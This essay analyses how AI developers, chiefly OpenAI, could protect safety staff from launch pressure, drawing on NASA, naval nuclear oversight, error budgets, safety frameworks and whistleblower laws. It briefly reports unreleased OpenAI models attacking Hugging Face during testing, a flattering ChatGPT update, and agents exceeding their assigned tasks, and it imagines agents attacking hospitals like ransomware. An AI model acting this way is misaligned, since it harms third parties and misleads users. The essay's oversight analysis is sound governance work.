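Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning, did not think OpenAI's recent caution was enough. His essay appeared in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, five days after the company cancelled GPT-6.1. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working. His main complaint, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), was that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take enough care.

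In Robinson's words, OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". This works if the company can fix each problem after it appears. Robinson argued that it will stop working once AI agents can act on their own, and asked readers to imagine agents behaving like a ransomware gang that never sleeps and locks up hospitals' computers. Patients might die before anyone noticed the mistake.

He wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he thought new rules and laws would not be enough because the problem lay in the culture. He also called for a new science of controlling dangerous autonomous systems.

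OpenAI did release models at the pace he described, shipping more than 20 updates in the year to February 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks, according to Tech Brew (2026). If a single team had tested each update in turn for nine days, the time reported for GPT-4o, the work would have taken about half the year. Many updates are minor and need less testing, but the team would also have to investigate incidents, build new tests and write the reports.

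The comparison with nuclear power has some weaknesses. A plant may run for decades with much the same design, so its staff have years to learn how it behaves, while an AI developer replaces its product within months. Engineers also know fairly precisely which failures they must prevent in a reactor, but nobody has a comparable list for a new AI model, which makes careful planning harder. Robinson's call for a new science suggests that he accepts this.

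American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and share lessons only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Robinson could reply that AI developers should apply the nuclear industry's lessons now instead of waiting for an accident of their own. This seems right for ordinary precautions such as backup safeguards and records of near misses.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This response addresses some of Robinson's concerns about safeguards, but not his complaint about the pace. The company could have cited GPT-6.1 as evidence that it stops when it finds a fault, though that would not show that it allows enough time to look for faults.

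### The case for learning through gradual release

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, a form of trial and error in which a company releases gradually more capable models and learns from how people use them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that this gives society time to adapt and is safer than developing a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once.

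The argument has a good statistical basis. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If the company then releases the model to a small group who hold 100,000 conversations, the fault will almost certainly appear, and about ten people will encounter it. Ten rude or flattering answers are acceptable if they reveal the problem before millions of people use the model, but ten successful attacks on hospitals are not.

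The flattering version of ChatGPT partly supports OpenAI's approach of releasing models gradually. Users recognised a problem that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. But expert testers had already sensed that something was wrong, and the results of the small trial before launch were misleading. Gradual release helps only if the company measures the right things and is willing to stop between stages.

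The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for this approach because it happened before OpenAI had released the models to anyone. A cautious launch can't limit harm that begins during training or testing. OpenAI made a similar point in August, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The time between release stages also matters. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said ordinary paying customers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to notice a fault as obvious as flattery, but probably not to find a dangerous capability of the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months.

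## Which arrangements protect a safety office from the schedule?

After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, congressional staff asked David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who had advised the accident board, how to design a safety office that could withstand pressure to launch. In *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012), he recalls answering that the office should be independent, involved, informed and informative.

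### Four requirements that conflict

An independent office can challenge what senior managers believe about the risks. An involved office takes part in everyday decisions, such as whether to waive a requirement or what to class as an anomaly. An informed office knows how people actually do the work, which may differ from the manual. An informative office uses that knowledge to show managers where the organisation is weak and what would help.

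Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict. Safety staff who work beside the builders every day may come to share their assumptions, while staff who keep their distance may end up "tabulating irrelevant counts". Access to the chief executive doesn't solve this, because an office that has it can still know too little about the work.

Woods calls another difficulty "cold water and an empty gun". A safety office raises questions that stop a project, but has nothing to offer when the builders ask how to fix the problem without missing their date. Woods therefore wants safety offices to have substantial money of their own to spend on solutions. At the invented battery company, the head of safety could have paid for extra test chambers, cutting a retest from ten days to two. The lead engineer would then have had a reason to mention the swollen cells.

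This is a design argument based on past accidents and research into how people notice problems. It doesn't compare offices that meet the four requirements with offices that don't. The bank study by Ellul and Yerramilli gives it some indirect support, since their results favoured a combination of arrangements over the standing of one risk officer.

### Inside research or outside it?

OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 brought the first two requirements, early involvement and the power to refuse, into conflict. Mark Chen argued that the merger would involve safety staff earlier, so that safety would be more than what The Next Web calls "a final checkpoint before launch". Critics worried about its effect on the power to refuse. The company had faced similar criticism in 2024, when it stopped keeping its Superalignment researchers "cloistered", as Holmes put it in *The Information*.

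The Columbia investigation offers some support both for separating safety staff from the teams they check and for keeping them close. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) warned that quality staff who belonged to the directorate preparing the shuttles might become too "familiar" with the work they were checking. It also found that NASA's system safety engineers were too far from mainstream engineering to have much effect on the shuttle's design.

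Early involvement helps most with faults that are easy to avoid during design and hard to remove later. The power to refuse matters most when a fault appears late, or when the builders already knew about it and chose to accept it. A company with only one of these protections will be exposed to the other kind of fault.

A safety office can give the design work and the release decision to different people. At the battery company, one safety engineer could join the design team in January and help choose the cells. Another, who had no part in the design, could read the test logs in September and decide whether to sign the release form. The second engineer would know less about the product, so this works only if the whole safety office can read the logs. The arrangement also needs more staff, and the second engineer may be reluctant to reject a design that a colleague helped to make.

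OpenAI could separate these jobs without undoing its merger. The staff who help researchers train a model could report to the vice-president of research and safety, and the staff who recommend whether to release it could report to someone else.

### Who pays the safety staff

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that NASA's programmes, by buying their own safety work, "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". It recommended that the safety office at headquarters have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

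Woods thought funding should be independent of headquarters too, and someone outside the normal chain of command should choose the safety office's leaders. The Node 2 deadline is a good reason to take this seriously. Money from headquarters would have protected safety staff from the shuttle programme's managers, but not from headquarters, which had set the deadline.

In a company, the equivalent would be for a committee of the board to set the safety office's budget and appoint its head. But directors meet only a few times a year and get most of their information from executives, so they may approve a budget without knowing whether it is enough. A new reporting line also achieves little if the old supervisor still controls people's pay, as Boeing's certification engineers found.

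The US Air Force used a separate organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, to verify that its rockets were ready. The corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described it as free of schedule and cost pressure, and reported that 2.9 per cent of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

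The board credited the checking with greatly reducing engineering errors, but the comparison doesn't establish how much of the fivefold difference came from independence. The Air Force may have flown more mature rockets, and a customer launching an expensive military satellite will pay for tests that a commercial customer would skip.

Independence also matters when investigating a failure. NASA's commercial crew programme at first investigated its own handling of the 2024 Starliner flight. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, called this arrangement "inconsistent with NASA's safety culture", according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Concern for the programme's reputation had also influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, although the costs were about a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category of mishap.

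### An authority that owns the waivers

A safety office usually checks whether a programme has followed the requirements. If the programme can waive those requirements itself, it can pass the check by waiving the ones it hasn't met. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, in a report by Warwick for *Flight International*.

The board proposed an independent technical authority, whose engineers would set the technical requirements and would be the only ones who could waive them. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which could have mattered after the foam strike of October 2002. Headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

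The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) says that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". NASA therefore had to produce a detailed plan for this reform before it flew the shuttle again, and the board wanted the agency to report to Congress every year on its progress.

NASA's first version gave the authority to individual experts, called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. Headquarters paid for their work from a pool of money, and they did not report to programme managers. On questions of human safety they ranked equally with those managers, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

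The arrangement didn't last long. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, which answered to the directors of its centres. Before a flight, the engineers would certify that the requirements were good enough to make the flight safe. The programme manager would certify that the vehicle met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied.

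Griffin's version kept the programme manager from rewriting the safety requirements. It gave authority over them to engineers who knew the hardware better than a distant expert would. But some of those engineers also worked on the projects whose requirements they controlled, which made them less independent.

Leveson's group had found in simulations that such an authority could lose its influence over time, and NASA was unsure how well its actual authority was working. In February 2017, a team began reviewing whether the agency was still meeting the intent of the Columbia report, and it proposed five changes (NASA, 2018).

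NASA's experience with Starliner suggests that an engineer with authority over every waiver can still grant the wrong ones if the contractor has most of the information. NASA bought flights from Boeing under a contract that limited how closely the agency looked at the capsule's development. Investigators found that this had left NASA without the knowledge it needed "to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft", Aerospace America reported. The agency approved variances (permitted departures from requirements) while it did not fully understand parts of the design.

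An AI developer could adopt a technical authority without copying NASA's bureaucracy. One group of engineers could decide which tests a model must pass and whether a failed test matters, and they would get no bonus for releasing the model on time. They would need access to the training records and enough computing power to repeat a test they doubted.

### The Navy's nuclear programme

Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the nuclear reactors in US warships, had run them for more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident when the Columbia board examined it. The record is strong, but it doesn't show that the risk was zero. Even if accidents happened once every 1,800 reactor-years on average, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of having none over that period.

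The organisation's director serves for at least eight years, so the person who approves a risky decision will probably still be there when the consequences appear. The director can also outlast several commanders who want a ship sooner.

Naval Reactors preserves knowledge through long service and written records of the reason for every technical requirement. If the battery company had kept such records, the product manager who wanted to drop the two-day rest before a heat test could have looked up the reason for it, a cell that had swelled. Senior headquarters staff at Naval Reactors also rotate through field posts, where they see how people operate the reactors.

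A safety office is better protected when leaders look for dissent and managers are responsible for critically examining any proposal that everyone agrees with. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggested that a manager might have said during the shuttle's last flight, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." That request would have given the engineers a reason to obtain pictures of the wing.

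Asking for objections is easy, but staff will stop offering them if nothing happens afterwards or if objectors' careers suffer. The Navy's structure makes the invitation more believable. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Admiral Frank "Skip" Bowman, then the director, told Congress that his organisation was one of the flattest possible and that he heard of safety problems as they happened. When a report goes straight to the director, doubts can't be removed from it on the way up, as they were from the reports about the shuttle's O-rings.

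Naval Reactors designs the navy's reactors, sets the rules for running them and is responsible for their safety. This offers some support for Chen's view that safety and technical work belong together. But its director doesn't have to compete for customers, and the programme has authority and money separate from the managers who must deliver the ships. Combining safety with research is riskier when the head of research is also under pressure to release models faster.

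A long term would be harmful if the director had poor judgement, because they would be difficult to remove. Reactor designs also change slowly, so eight years of experience stays useful. An AI developer might do better to appoint its head of safety for three or four years. During that term, only the board of directors could dismiss the head of safety, and it would have to record its reasons. This would not stop a frustrated head of safety from resigning.

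### Error budgets

Arguments about safety are easier to settle before a launch is at stake. Google's engineers use this principle to manage the reliability of online services. Their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period.

If a service has a target of working 99.9 per cent of the time, it may fail for 0.1 per cent. Over 30 days, that is

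30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

Suppose a faulty update causes a 25-minute outage on the third of the month, leaving 18.2 minutes in the service's downtime budget. On the twelfth, another update causes a 20-minute outage, which exceeds the budget by 1.8 minutes, so the team stops launching features and works on reliability. If the team counts failures over the previous 30 days, it can launch again once the first outage is more than 30 days old, provided nothing else goes wrong.

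The builders and the reliability staff agree on the target in advance, and a monitoring system counts the minutes of downtime, so nobody has to prove that the next launch is dangerous. Builders have a reason to test carefully, because an outage may delay their own next feature. Since the budget allows some downtime, reliability staff can't demand perfection, and a team that has used only two of its 43.2 minutes can take more risks.

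An error budget rule can fail if managers lower the target whenever it becomes inconvenient, or grant so many exceptions that launches never stop. Some exceptions are necessary, and Google's published example policy still permits security fixes and urgent repairs while launches are stopped. It also allows the chief technology officer to settle disputes. The evidence that error budgets work comes mostly from the engineers who use them.

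AI developers could use the method for frequent, minor faults, such as a model going beyond its assigned task. If a company allowed one such fault per 10,000 tasks and its agents carried out a million tasks a month, the monthly budget would be 100 faults. A team that reached 100 by the middle of the month would have to stop adding features.

But the method is unsuitable for disasters such as the theft of power-grid passwords or a successful attack on a hospital. No monthly number of these would be acceptable, and a company that acted only after the first one would be too late. The method also works only for faults that someone measures. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, so its flattering update would have used none of the budget.

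### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

AI developers have written safety frameworks for severe harms, linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the tests and safeguards it needs. Unlike an error budget, a framework is supposed to take effect before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's framework helped slow the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. But developers can change the frameworks they have to follow, and they have done so repeatedly.

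| Date | Framework | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Removed persuasion from the tracked risks; allowed weaker requirements if a rival released a dangerous model | Added reports on whether safeguards work |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Narrowed the insider threats that its security had to withstand | |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | | Added harmful manipulation; extended reviews to some large internal uses |
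| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Withdrew the promise to pause training | Added regular public risk reports |

Some of this rewriting is healthy. Developers wrote the first frameworks before they knew much about the models the frameworks would cover, and a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing should change. Google DeepMind extended its reviews to models used inside the company, which looks wise now that unreleased OpenAI models have broken into Hugging Face.

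Other changes are harder to judge. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework eight months after reporting that GPT-4o had crossed the "medium" threshold for it. The company said it would handle the risk through its other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind came to nearly the opposite conclusion five months later, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

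Timing can also make a change look suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The change may have been reasonable, since it is very hard to stop a skilled insider from stealing a model. But a company that finds its own rule too strict shortly before a launch is in much the same position as the shuttle managers who waived their own requirements.

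OpenAI's clause about rivals is a more open form of the same problem. The company says it would relax its requirements only after confirming that the risks had really changed and announcing the adjustment publicly, and that it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, but a safety office that relies on the framework could find its requirements weakened by another company's decision, just when competition was greatest.

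A company could stay free to correct its framework without letting a launch team rewrite it. For example, stricter rules could apply immediately, while looser ones would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. Executives would then have to loosen a rule months before they knew which launch it would help. An exception for an obvious error could require board approval.

Most frameworks have focused on a model's release, but that is changing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that begin during research, when the company keeps models in isolated environments, and continue while its own staff use the models. Earlier checks would give safety staff a say before anyone sets a release date.

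### What the law requires

A legal duty can help a safety office because executives can't waive it. The new AI laws give safety staff some duties they can cite, but they mostly require companies to write rules, follow them and report what happened.

The European Union goes furthest in describing how a developer should organise its safety work. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

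The safety chapter requires signatories to define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who checks that the process works. A company can meet this requirement by having a senior executive monitor its risk work, provided that executive isn't also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety doesn't seem to qualify, though the company could give the task to someone else.

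Signatories must also provide suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that never received the computing power it was promised, as reportedly happened to Superalignment, could cite this commitment. But the code doesn't set a minimum, so the team would still have to argue about how much was suitable.

According to the code's section on risk culture, signs of a healthy company include leaders who welcome challenge, staff who are independent enough to assess risks without bias, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys can reveal trouble early, as Boeing's did, but they are less useful if executives don't act on the answers.

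The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is enough to matter in an argument about a launch date.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of the AI models that require the most computing power. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

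Under SB 53, a developer's breach of its own safety framework can now be illegal, but the developer may still change the framework. It has 30 days after a significant revision to publish the new version and justify the changes. It could therefore loosen a rule, launch a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The explanation might embarrass the company, but it would come too late to help the safety staff who had relied on the old rule.

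New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar to those of SB 53, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed this ban, which was the part of the bill closest to a legal power to stop a release.

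The state penalties are small compared with the cost of a delay. In the earlier hypothetical example, postponing a launch by a week cost $10 million, ten times the maximum fine for one violation in California. A company that cared only about the fine might choose to pay it, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could do more damage than the fine through lost customers and lawsuits.

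In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but possible court challenges make these laws a less certain source of support for safety offices.

### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, including many safety staff at large AI developers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send each person who uses it a monthly update on what is being done, and inform directors and senior officers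 of the reports every quarter.

In court, if employees show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A rule like this would help someone in David Lochridge's position at OceanGate.

The protection has large gaps. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A safety engineer who is given one week to do four weeks of testing may have no evidence of a danger on that scale, because the tests were meant to find it. The law also does not include outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report, so it would not obviously have helped Tomek Korbak, who said that OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR.

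The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They protect workers who report a breach internally or to a public authority and, in limited circumstances, those who go to the press. But a court case can take years, and compensation doesn't restore an engineer's influence over a model the company has already released.

Companies can reduce the need for whistleblowing by letting outsiders see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. Clear rules on talking to employees would address one of the main complaints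 of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October.

Embedded assessors don't depend on the managers whose work they examine for promotion, and they can see evidence that a regulator might not know to request. But they are less independent than a regulator because they need the company's permission to be there. If an assessor's criticism threatened a launch, OpenAI could decline to invite the assessor's organisation back, though it would have to explain why to the other three organisations and its own staff.
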